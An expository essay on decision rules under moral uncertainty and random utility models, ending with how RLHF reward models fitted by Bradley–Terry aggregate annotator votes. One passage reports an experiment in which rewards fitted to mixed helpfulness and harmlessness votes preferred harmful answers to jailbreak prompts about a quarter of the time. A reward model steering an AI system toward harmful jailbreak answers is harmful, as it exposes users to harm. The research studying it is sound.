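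Newberry and Ord think this parliament finds compromises that averaging misses. Suppose B were worth only 4 under each function. An averager would then never choose B, because with any weights that add up to 1, either A or C averages at least 5. Some people would still prefer B to an option that is worthless under one of the functions. But a fair coin toss between A and C beats B under both functions, with an expected value of 5. The case for B therefore depends on coin tosses being unavailable, or on an objection to them that neither value function captures.

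Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of the delegates rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. Considering all of life's decisions in one session would remove the inconsistency but make the method unusable. They connect this to Nick Beckstead's argument, originally about uncertain facts, that any rule for acting under uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or intransitive.

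In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of averaging, one that normalises the theories by a feature such as variance. In the abstract of the published version (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024), they call it an open question which method is better. Judging by Jenny's case, averaging has the advantage wherever a defensible common scale exists. Without one, averaging depends on the choice of a normalisation and bargaining on the choice of a disagreement point, and the value functions don't settle either choice.

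## What choices result from drawing one value function at random?

Drawing means picking one value function at random and following it. It requires only credences and rankings, not a common scale or a disagreement point. Psychologists and economists have studied such choices for almost a century, mostly to describe how people behave, and have worked out exactly which patterns of choice drawing can produce.

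### The random utility representation

Write P(x, M) for the probability that a policy chooses option x from menu M. If the policy draws, then

P(x, M) = the total credence in the value functions that rank x highest in M.

Now suppose we know only the choice probabilities. A *random utility representation* is a probability distribution over value functions that satisfies this equation for every option on every menu. The distribution has to be the same for all menus, because we could reproduce any choice probabilities if we could use a different one for each menu.

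In the three-option example, a policy that draws one value function at random never chooses B from the full menu. When B is paired with one other option, the policy chooses it over A with probability 0.4, because function 2 ranks B above A, and over C with probability 0.6, because function 1 ranks B above C.

These probabilities depend only on how each function ranks the options. Multiplying function 2 by 10 made the averaging policy switch from B to C, but it doesn't change the probabilities when we draw a function at random, and neither would squaring every value in the table. Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, proves that a distribution over value functions and a distribution over rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. We can convert functions to rankings by adding up the probabilities of all the functions that share a ranking, and convert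 rankings back to functions by numbering the options in each ranking from the bottom up and using the numbers as values. Three options have six possible rankings, and four have 24.

Drawing therefore avoids some of the problems of the rules in the previous section. The third function, which decided the averaging policy's choice with a credence of only 0.001, raises the probability of C from 0.4 to just 0.401 under drawing. Splitting function 1 into two nearly identical versions, which changed the choice under My Favourite Theory, has no effect. But drawing ignores stakes. A function with a credence of 0.4 decides the choice with probability 0.4, whether the options differ trivially under that function or by thousands of lives.

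The definition also rules out ties. If a function ranked two options equally, we would count its credence towards both, and the probabilities for that pair would add up to more than 1. A policy whose value functions can produce ties needs a separate rule to break them.

The idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to explain why a person who compares the same two handwriting samples repeatedly doesn't always prefer the same one. He supposed that the perceived excellence of each sample varies between occasions, following a bell curve, and that the person prefers whichever sample seems better at the time. In his simplest case, the two perceptions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. If the person then prefers the first sample in about 84% of comparisons, the centres of the two curves are about 1.4σ apart. Thurstone first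 applied the law to one person making many judgments, then extended it to a group of people making one judgment each. He considered the extension safe if prejudices about particular features of the samples did not split the group.

Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied random rankings more generally. Thurstone's bell curves and the logit model are both special cases of a random utility representation. Much of the later theory concerns the conditions that choice probabilities must satisfy if they come from some distribution over rankings, whatever its shape.

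### Regularity

The simplest consequence of drawing is *regularity*, the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The proof takes two lines:

A value function that ranks x highest in a menu still ranks x highest after other options are removed. Removing other options therefore can't lower the probability of drawing a value function that ranks x highest.

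Drawing with fixed credences satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option to the menu can't raise the probability of choosing one already there. Some forms of averaging violate regularity. When a policy normalised its value functions over the menu, adding z raised the probability of y from 0 to 1. People sometimes violate regularity too, so drawing doesn't describe all human choice.

### Reconstructing the rankings of three options

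With three options, we only need to check regularity, because we can calculate the probability of every ranking directly. Suppose a policy chooses x, y and z from the full menu with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In pairs, it chooses x over y with probability 0.6, x over z with probability 0.7 and y over z with probability 0.6.

The functions that rank x above y have a total probability of 0.6. Among these, the ones that rank x first have a total probability of 0.5. The rest must rank z first, x second and y third, so the ranking zxy has a probability of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. For each of the other five rankings, we likewise take the probability of choosing the middle option over the bottom one and subtract the probability of choosing the middle option from the full menu.

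| Ranking | Middle chosen over bottom | Middle chosen from full menu | Probability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| xzy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| yxz | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| yzx | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| zxy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| zyx | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The six probabilities add up to 1 and reproduce the original data. For example, the rankings with x first have a total probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the three that place x above z total 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

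Each entry in the last column is the difference between an option's probability in a pair and its probability in the full menu. Regularity guarantees that none of these differences is negative. Im (2024), in slides on *Stochastic Choice Theory* by Tomasz Strzalecki, gives an example where one is negative. A policy chooses x with probability 0.3 from x and y, but 0.5 from x, y and z. The ranking zxy would need a probability of −0.2, so no distribution over value functions can produce these choices.

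### Why regularity is not enough for four options

With four or more options, choices can satisfy regularity and still have no random utility representation. For example, suppose a policy choosing among w, x, y and z picks each option with probability 0.5 from every pair and 0.25 from the full menu. From {x, y, z} and from {w, x, y}, it picks x with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. From {w, x, z} and from {w, y, z}, it picks each option with probability one third.

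Regularity holds throughout, since every probability in a menu of three lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but the policy still can't result from drawing one value function at random. The value functions that rank x above y must have a total probability of 0.5. Adding either z or w on its own to this pair doesn't reduce the probability of x, so none of these functions can rank z or w above x. They must then all rank x first, which means the policy should choose x from the full menu with probability 0.5, but it does so with probability 0.25.

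Regularity doesn't rule out this pattern because it only compares a menu with a larger one, and the problem is how the effect of adding one option depends on whether another is present. Adding z doesn't lower the probability of x when w is absent, but halves it when w is present. If one value function is drawn at random, adding z can't lower the probability of x by more when w is present than when it is absent, because some of the value functions that rank z above x may already rank w above x.

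### The Block–Marschak sums

The *Block–Marschak sums* extend this check to menus of every size. For an option x on a menu M, the sum is

S(x, M) = Σ (−1)^k P(x, N),

where N runs over M itself and all the larger menus that contain it, and k is the number of options that N adds to M. The sum measures the probability of the value functions that rank x above everything else in M but below everything outside M. With the four options w, x, y and z, the sums for x take these forms:

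| Menu M | Sum for x | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | P(x, wxyz) | x is first |
| x, y, z | P(x, xyz) − P(x, wxyz) | w is above x, and y and z are below it |
| x, y | P(x, xy) − P(x, xyz) − P(x, wxy) + P(x, wxyz) | w and z are above x, and y is below it |
| x | 1 − (sum over three pairs) + (sum over three menus of three) − P(x, wxyz) | x is last |

In the third row, for example, P(x, xy) covers every function that ranks x above y. We subtract those that also rank x above z, and then those that also rank x above w. This subtracts twice the functions that rank x above all three other options, so we add them back once. The result is the probability that x ranks above y but below both w and z. This method, called inclusion–exclusion, works for any number of options.

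In the three-option reconstruction, the sum for x on the menu containing only x is 1 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. This equals the total for yzx and zyx, the two rankings with x last. In the four-option case where the reconstruction failed, the sum for x on the menu of x and y is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

Block and Marschak showed that if the policy draws one value function at random, every Block–Marschak sum must be at least 0, because a probability can't be negative. The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, showing that if every sum is at least 0, there is a random utility representation. According to Saito, the economists Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik obtained the same result in 1986 without knowing about Falmagne's. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) also credits Monderer (1992) and Fiorini (2004) with proofs.

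We can understand the converse by treating the sums as flows, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) does. Suppose we draw the full menu at the top of a page, and from each menu draw a line down to every menu that has one option fewer. The line that removes x from M carries a flow of S(x, M). A total flow of 1 leaves the full menu, and Saito shows that at every nonempty menu below it the flow coming in equals the flow going out. If no flow is negative, we can split the total into paths that run from the full menu to the empty one. The order in which a path removes the options is a ranking, and the flow along the path is that ranking's probability.

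In the reconstruction, a flow of 0.5 follows the path that removes x first, leaving the menu of y and z. Of this flow, 0.3 follows the path that removes y next and 0.2 follows the path that removes z next, so the order xyz has probability 0.3 and xzy has probability 0.2. With four or more options, several paths can meet at one menu and then separate again, so there may be more than one way to split the flow and more than one distribution that fits the same choices.

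Calculating the test's 5,120 sums for ten options requires the choice probabilities for all 1,013 menus of at least two options. Im reports that, for four options, checking regularity and the condition in the third row is enough.

Passing the test doesn't prove that anybody follows a value function. *Irrational Random Utility Models* includes a lemma that mixing two sets of choice probabilities mixes their Block–Marschak sums in the same proportions. A positive sum in one group can therefore outweigh a negative one in another. Suppose 95% of a population makes the choices in the three-option reconstruction. The other 5% always choose x from the full menu and from x and z, but always choose y from x and y and from y and z. No ranking fits the second group, because they choose x over y when z is available but y over x when it is not. Their sum for x on the menu of x and y is −1. For the whole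 population, that sum is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.045. The other sums are also positive, so some distribution over rankings reproduces the population's choice probabilities, even though 5% of its members make choices that fit no ranking.

### Testing choices when some menus are missing

We often don't observe choices from every menu. If somebody has only chosen between pairs of options, regularity imposes no useful restriction and we can't calculate the Block–Marschak sums. In the 1970s, the economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a test, published in 1990, that works with whatever menus we have observed.

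Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, states the test geometrically. The list of all observed choice probabilities gives the coordinates of a point. A policy that follows a single ranking always makes the same choice from a given menu, so its list contains only zeros and ones. Drawing a ranking at random produces a weighted average of these lists. A policy's choices therefore have a random utility representation exactly when its point lies in the *convex hull* of the rankings' points, the set of all their weighted averages.

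*Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) gives an example with three options, x, y and z. Suppose we observe only the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so each possible record is a point in a cube. Someone with the ranking xyz chooses x over y and y over z but not z over x, so their point is (1, 1, 0). The six possible rankings occupy six of the cube's eight corners. The remaining two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), would require circular preferences. The convex hull of the six rankings' points is the cube with those two corners cut off.

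If all three probabilities are 1/2, the point is at the centre of the cube, and drawing each ranking with probability 1/6 produces it. If all three are 3/4, the point is in one of the pieces we cut off. No ranking makes more than two of the three choices, so drawing can't produce probabilities that add up to more than 2, and these add up to 2.25. When the three probabilities are equal, drawing can produce them only if they are between 1/3 and 2/3.

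McFadden and Richter's condition, the *axiom of revealed stochastic preference*, generalises this argument. It applies to any finite list of choices, each consisting of a menu and an option on it, with repetitions allowed. The probabilities of the listed choices must not add up to more than the largest number of them that any one ranking would make. Drawing always satisfies the axiom, because the probabilities add up to the average number of listed choices that the drawn ranking would make, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Conversely, if a point is outside the convex hull, a flat surface separates it from the hull. Stoye shows how to turn the equation of that surface into a list of choices that violates the axiom.

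The axiom covers infinitely many lists, and *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that many of the resulting inequalities are redundant. Finitely many are enough, but Stoye explains that finding them takes too much computation in general. Border recommends a more direct method, using linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to look for non-negative ranking probabilities that match the data. This works well with a few options, but ten options already have more than 3.6 million rankings, and the probability of each is a separate unknown.

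### Drawing when the options are lotteries

So far, the options could be anything. If they are lotteries, and each candidate value function ranks them by expected value, drawing one function at random has further consequences that are easier to interpret. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* (2006) proves that a policy's choices have a random utility representation with such functions exactly when they satisfy regularity, linearity, extremeness and mixture continuity.

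With three possible prizes, we can picture the choices in a triangle with one prize at each corner. Every lottery over the prizes is a point in the triangle, closer to a corner when that prize is more likely. Under any one value function, lotteries with the same expected value lie on a straight line, and these lines are parallel, so we can represent the function by an arrow perpendicular to them that points towards higher values. Drawing a value function at random means picking an arrow at random and choosing, from a menu of lotteries, the point furthest in the arrow's direction.

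Multiplying all of a function's values by a positive number doesn't change the direction of its arrow, so drawing a function at random still doesn't require a common scale across functions. But the relative sizes of the differences between values within each function now matter. For example, raising B from 7 to 8 under function 1 changes the arrow's direction and how the function ranks some lotteries, even though it still ranks A, B and C in the same order.

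Regularity, which Gul and Pesendorfer call monotonicity, again means that adding an option can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen. A new point in the triangle may be further along some arrows than all the old points, and it is then chosen whenever one of those arrows is drawn. It can't move an old point further along any arrow, so no old point is chosen more often than before.

*Linearity* is the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern applied to choice probabilities. If every point on the menu moves halfway towards some fixed point, the menu keeps its shape at half the size, so each arrow selects the same option as before. In practice, the move means that a coin toss decides whether the policy receives its choice from the menu or a fixed prize. Under linearity, adding the coin toss doesn't change how likely the policy is to choose each option. A policy violates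 linearity if, given two chances of winning the same prize, it takes the higher chance with a probability equal to that chance. Offered 80% and 20%, it takes the 80% chance with probability 0.8, but if both chances are halved, it takes the higher one with probability only 0.4.

*Extremeness* means that the policy gives probability zero to any lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. The expected value of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected values of the lotteries in it, so the mixture can't be better than the best of them, and it can equal the best only if they are all tied.

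Suppose the menu consists of A, C and a fair coin toss between them. Function 1 favours A and function 2 favours C, so drawing never selects the toss. It also never selects B from the menu of A, B and C, because neither function ranks B first. But B is a corner of the triangle, so another value function could rank it first, and adding that function to the candidates would make the policy sometimes choose B. No added function could lead it to choose the toss unless that function ranked A and C equally. Extremeness also distinguishes drawing from bargaining, which can favour a lottery between A and B over either one alone.

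*Mixture continuity* concerns blended menus. Suppose the policy must choose one option from A and B and one from B and C, and a coin toss will decide which of its two choices it receives. This is a single menu of four lotteries, one for each pair of choices. Under function 1, the best pair is A from the first menu and B from the second. Under function 2, it is B and then C. The policy therefore selects these pairs with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and never selects A and then C. If it drew a value function separately for each menu, it would choose A and then C with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. We can therefore learn from blended menus, but not from separate ones, which choices go together under the same value function.

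Mixture continuity requires the choice probabilities to change gradually as we change the proportions in which we blend two menus. The *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) describes a policy that violates this. It picks each of two lotteries half the time when they are offered alone, but always picks the mixture based on the first lottery once we blend in even the slightest amount of a certain second menu.

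For each of the four conditions, the supplement gives a policy that violates it and satisfies the other three, so none of the four is redundant. The policy that violates extremeness, when offered chances of 0, 50% and 100% of winning a prize, takes them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its choices satisfy regularity, linearity and continuity, but it sometimes takes the 50% chance, which a policy that draws one value function at random would never do.

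Gul and Pesendorfer prefer their conditions to tests like the axiom of revealed stochastic preference because an experimenter can check each condition separately and see which one fails. Researchers had already learned a great deal about human choice by testing independence this way. The four conditions don't mention the Block–Marschak sums, even though regularity alone is too weak for four ordinary options. Lotteries provide many more menus, and the conditions link the choice probabilities on all of them.

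The theorem's proof uses distributions under which ties have zero probability, but with a short list of candidate functions, ties can have positive probability. For example, Function 1 gives B a value of 7, the same value it gives a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Gul and Pesendorfer's supplement breaks ties by drawing a second value function from a distribution that almost never produces ties. The resulting choices still meet all four conditions.

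They fail a stronger continuity condition, which requires the choice probabilities to change gradually as we adjust the lotteries. Suppose the menu consists of B and a lottery between A and C. When the lottery's chance of A is 69%, both functions rank B higher, so the policy always chooses B. At 71%, function 1 ranks the lottery higher, so the policy chooses it with probability 0.6. If we instead spread credence smoothly over a continuous range of value functions, this probability would rise gradually.

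## What is assumed when the uncertainty is given a particular distribution?

We can draw a ranking from any distribution over rankings, but even ten options have too many rankings for anyone to assign a probability to each. Economists, psychologists and AI developers therefore pick a family of distributions that they can describe with a few numbers. Each family rules out some patterns of choice before anyone collects data.

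### Errors around one value function

The most common family starts from a single value function v. On each occasion, option x appears to be worth v(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a random error, and the decision-maker takes whichever option appears best. The errors for different options are independent and have the same distribution. This amounts to drawing a value function at random, because each set of errors turns v into a slightly different one. All the functions that can be drawn are scattered around one centre.

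Normally distributed errors give the *probit* model, which includes Thurstone's simplest case. Errors with an extreme-value distribution, a curve like a bell with a longer tail on the right, give the *logit* model:

P(x, M) = exp(v(x)) / Σ exp(v(y)), where the sum runs over every option y in M.

We can derive this formula by imagining an alarm clock for each option. If an option appears to be worth U, its alarm rings at time exp(−U), so the alarm for the option that appears best rings first. With extreme-value errors, the alarm for x rings at a constant rate of exp(v(x)), however long it has been silent. The probability that it rings before the others is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

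In a choice between two options, only the difference in value matters. A difference of 1 gives the better option a probability of 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Probit gives nearly the same curve, differing by at most about one percentage point when the units are suitably chosen.

Both models treat the frequency of a choice as a measure of how strong the preference is. That is plausible when one person makes the same noisy judgment many times. But in a population, a 73% share for x could mean that everyone slightly prefers x, or that 73% strongly prefer x and 27% strongly prefer y. A model with one value function and independent errors assumes that everyone has the same slight preference for x.

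### Luce's condition and the two buses

The logit model has a property that the psychologist Duncan Luce made the basis of his theory of choice in 1959. If we divide the probability of x by the probability of y, the sums cancel and leave exp(v(x) − v(y)), which doesn't depend on the menu:

P(x, M) / P(y, M) = P(x, N) / P(y, N) for all menus M and N that contain both options.

*Luce's condition* therefore requires the odds of x against y to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Economists also call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conversely, if the condition holds and every option on a menu has a positive probability, the logit formula can reproduce all the choice probabilities. We can pick any option as a reference, give it a value of 0, and set v(x) to the logarithm of the odds of x against it.

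A standard example shows why the condition is too strong. A commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. Under the condition, the odds of the car against the red bus must stay at 1 to 1. The odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1, so the logit model gives each option a probability of 1/3. The sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half the time and splits the other half between the buses. If the company ran buses in nine colours, the logit model would predict that the commuter drives on one day in ten.

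Drawing from four rankings, each with a probability of 1/4, gives the sensible answer:

- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
- blue bus, red bus, car

The car comes first in two of the four, so its probability is 1/2 whether one bus is available or both. Each bus has a probability of 1/4 when all three options are available. Adding the blue bus therefore raises the odds of the car against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's condition.

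The prediction is wrong because it assumes that the errors are independent, when anything that makes the red bus look good on a given morning will make the blue bus look good too. The extreme-value distribution isn't the cause, since independent normal errors around three equal values also give each option a probability of 1/3.

Similarity also matters in pairs. Suppose people are evenly split between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and we add a small voucher to the Paris trip that raises its value by 0.05. The logit model predicts that 51% will choose Paris with the voucher over Rome, and also that only 51% will choose Paris with the voucher over Paris without it. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, correct this by dividing the difference in value by a measure of how different the options are:

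P(x over y) = F((U(x) − U(y)) / ‖x − y‖),

where U is a linear value function over the options' attributes, F is an increasing function and ‖x − y‖ is a distance between the attributes. The two Paris trips are very close together, so even a small difference in value can make the choice almost certain. Paris and Rome are far apart, so the same difference has little effect. The correction needs data on attributes, which the plain logit model doesn't.

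### Mixed logit

Another way to relax Luce's condition is to use several value functions and give each its own logit errors. This is the *mixed logit* model:

P(x, M) = Σᵢ pᵢ exp(vᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(vᵢ(y)).

A mixture of value functions can violate Luce's condition even though each function satisfies it on its own. For the commuter, one function could assign 10 to the car and 0 to each bus, and another could assign 0 to the car and 10 to each bus. If each function has probability 1/2, the commuter chooses the car with probability almost exactly 1/2 and each bus with probability almost exactly 1/4.

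The same trick lets mixed logit approximate any random utility representation. For each ranking, we number the options from the bottom up and multiply by 10 to get their values. The best available option is then worth at least 10 more than the next best, so the logit formula gives it a probability above 99.99% on every menu. Mixing these value functions with the same probabilities as their rankings reproduces the original choices almost exactly, and a larger multiplier makes the error as small as we like. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies mixed logit to the training of AI systems, credits the general approximation result to the economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train.

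The argument assumes that any option can be assigned any value. Applied researchers usually describe each option by a few characteristics, such as price and quality, and let only the weights on those characteristics vary between people. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, worked out when this restricted version can still approximate every random utility model. In nearly all cases, the number of characteristics must be at least the number of options minus one.

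An example with three options and one characteristic shows the problem. Suppose the options are small, medium and large, with sizes 1, 2 and 3. A person's value for an option is their weight b times its size, plus a bonus for that option that is the same for everybody. If somebody ranks medium first, its value exceeds the average of the values of small and large. The weight b cancels out of that comparison, because 2b is the average of b and 3b, so medium must exceed the average for everybody. Nobody can then rank medium last. The model therefore can't represent a population in which half the people rank medium first and half rank it last, and adding independent errors doesn't fix this.

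Chang and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with sales data on four DVD products that have two characteristics, one fewer than their condition requires. The restricted model could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible rankings or represent substantial switching between products 1 and 3. Chang and colleagues then imagine a retailer who must stop selling product 1 or product 2, where product 3 earns the highest margin and product 4 stands for buying nothing. In their example, a quarter of customers rank the products 1, 3, 2, 4 and would switch to product 3 if product 1 disappeared. Another quarter rank them 2, 4, 3, 1 and would buy nothing if product 2 disappeared. The retailer should drop product 1, but the restricted model can't predict the switch to product 3, so a retailer relying on it may drop product 2 instead.

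Adding characteristics, such as the square of the price, makes the model more flexible. But *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) points out that the full mixed logit's flexibility makes its distribution hard to recover from data, whereas the distribution is identifiable when the value functions are linear. Researchers who want a unique answer therefore have an incentive to use a model that may be too narrow.

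### Single-crossing families

We can get a unique answer more transparently by assuming that the candidate value functions lie in a known order. In a *single-crossing* family, the preference between any two options switches at most once as we move along this order. Attitudes to risk often work this way. If a cautious investor prefers a risky investment to a safe one, every less cautious investor does too.

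Suppose x is a safe investment, y is moderate and z is risky. From the most cautious investor to the boldest, the rankings might be xyz, yxz, yzx and zyx. Suppose also that 30% of investors choose x over y, 50% choose x over z and 80% choose y over z. Only xyz puts x above y, so 30% of investors have that ranking. Both xyz and yxz put x above z, so yxz has a share of 50% − 30% = 20%. Similarly, yzx has 80% − 50% = 30%, and zyx has the remaining 20%. Choices from each pair show the share of investors on either side of the point where the preference between those two options switches, so choices from pairs are enough to determine the whole distribution.

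The method works because a single-crossing family contains few rankings. With n options, at most n(n − 1)/2 switches are possible, and therefore at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. That is at most four of the six rankings of three options, and 46 of the 3.6 million rankings of ten. The investors' family excludes anybody who ranks the moderate investment last. In the previous section's reconstruction, all six rankings of three options had positive probability, so no single-crossing family could produce those choices. If the single-crossing assumption is wrong, the fact that the answer is unique is no reason to trust it. The assumption is most credible when the candidates differ in one respect, such as caution, and least credible when they come from different moral theories.

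Any two value functions form a single-crossing family, because a switch can occur in only one place. The restriction therefore rules nothing out in the three-option example.

### Random value functions or random errors

When the options are lotteries, randomness can enter in two places. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the values of the prizes are random, and the decision-maker then compares expected values. Experimenters often calculate each lottery's expected value under one fixed function instead, then add an independent error to the result. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) show in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that the two approaches can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether people maximise expected value.

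Suppose a small prize is worth 10 and a large one is worth 16. A person first chooses between the small prize for sure and a 50% chance of the large one, which have expected values of 10 and 8. She then makes the same choice with both probabilities divided by ten, so the expected values are 1 and 0.8. If we draw her value function for the prizes at random, she is just as likely to choose the small-prize option the second time as the first, because dividing both expected values by ten doesn't change which is larger.

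If we add logit errors to the expected values instead, their difference shrinks from 2 to 0.2 while the errors stay the same size. The probability of choosing the small prize falls from 88% to 55%. With independent errors in the two choices, she switches from the small prize to the large one about 40% of the time and the other way only about 7% of the time. Researchers call this pattern the common ratio effect and usually take it as a violation of the independence condition, closely related to Allais's problem. Here the pattern arises even though the underlying value function satisfies independence.

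Added errors have other odd consequences. Offered a 51% or a 50% chance of the prize worth 10, she takes the lower chance 47.5% of the time, because the expected values differ by only 0.1. No value function that increases with the amount of the prize would lead her to do this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid, drawing on a book by Strzalecki, add that this kind of error can make the more cautious of two people appear less cautious. There is also zero probability of a draw that ranks all lotteries by expected value, because each lottery has its own error.

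McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that random errors could explain much of the evidence for the common ratio effect. They asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are also unreliable under the same kind of error. They propose testing only whether the majority choice changes between the two pairs of lotteries, since shrinking a difference in value can weaken a majority but can't reverse it. In a collection of 143 experiments, 41% show a common ratio effect by this test and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, the figures are 10% and 10%. The effect therefore seems real in the cases researchers have traditionally studied, but much weaker outside them.

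### Fitting one reward to many people

Companies that train AI chatbots often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these votes to fit a reward function and then train the chatbot to produce answers with a high reward. The fitting normally uses the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

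*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is the logit model for two options. It assumes that everybody has the same value function r and that all disagreement comes from error.

Suppose the three-option example describes a population in which 60% of people have function 1 and 40% have function 2, and everybody votes for the option they value more. The 60% rank the options A, B, C, and the 40% rank them C, B, A. A therefore beats both B and C, and B beats C, each with 60% of the vote.

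No reward function fits these votes exactly. Odds of 3 to 2 for A over B and for B over C would require odds of 9 to 4 for A over C, or 69% of the votes. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit assigns rewards of about 0.27 to A, 0 to B and −0.27 to C. Training the chatbot to maximise this reward makes it produce A, even though A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 7.

The fitted order follows a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which ranks options by the average share of votes they win against the others. A wins 60% on average, B 50% and C 40%. The two orders must agree because raising r(a) slightly keeps improving the likelihood of the votes until the model's total of predicted wins for a equals the actual total. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the win rates.

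Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this result for what they call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's votes but isn't an input to the reward function. Examples include the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The low-income minority badly needs this information. The votes record how many people prefer each answer but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

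Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted order matches the order of average values if the deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every option, so fitting one reward is harmless in that case. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because people's opinions vary far more about the grants than about most other content. In general, no method can recover the order of average values from such votes alone. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to C and 40% prefer C to A, the votes are the same whether the minority cares as much as the majority or ten times as much.

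The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the three-option example, the 40% who prefer C could pretend to prefer B to C. B's average share would then rise from 50% to 70%, ahead of A's 60%, and those people would get an option they value at 7 instead of 0.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option was worth a. At 0.8 or above, it was equally likely to be worth 2a or nothing, so every option's average value was a. An option at 0.9 was therefore worth more on average than one at 0.7, but its average vote share was 50%, compared with 80% for the option at 0.7. The fitted reward closely followed the vote shares rather than the average values.

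The researchers then used real votes on chatbot answers. Half of the annotators' comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful, and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward function was fitted without labels showing which was which. The researchers tested the fitted rewards on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. They also measured how often each reward matched people's judgments of which of two answers to a harmless question was more helpful.

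| Votes used to fit the reward | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward fitted to both sets of votes scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a spread of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its spread reduced the failure rate to 13.4% in the best version, which agreed with the helpfulness votes 66.2% of the time. The experiment supports the idea that mixing two standards contributes to jailbreaks, though the reward fitted only to helpfulness did worse than the one fitted to both.

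### How much value can be lost

Individual errors can help because people make fewer of them when they care more. To see this, suppose we divide the values in the three-option example by 10, so that they run from 0 to 1, and each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. They prefer a to b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where u is their value function and a larger β means fewer errors.

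| β | A over B | A over C | B over C | Average share of A | Average share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 55% | 57% | 51% | 55% |
| 10 | 57% | 60% | 62% | 59% | 52% |

When β is 1, somebody who values one option 0.7 more than another picks it 67% of the time, and somebody who values it 0.3 more picks it 57% of the time. The people who care more choose more consistently, so the fitted reward correctly ranks B first. When β is 10, the same two people pick their preferred option 99.9% and 95% of the time. They are now almost equally consistent, so the fitted reward ranks A first because more people prefer it.

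Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. They define a training method's *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. When β is 10, fitting a reward to the example's votes yields a ratio of 7/6, or about 1.17. For other populations, the ratio can be much higher. If each person gives only one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

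(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

The proof constructs a population whose votes don't show which option has the highest average value. With β = 5 and a large number of options, a minority of about 2.5% values one special option at 1 and the others at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always votes for the special option, while the majority votes almost at random with a slight tilt against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of options splits the vote equally, even though the special option's average value is about 0.025 and the others' is about 0.01.

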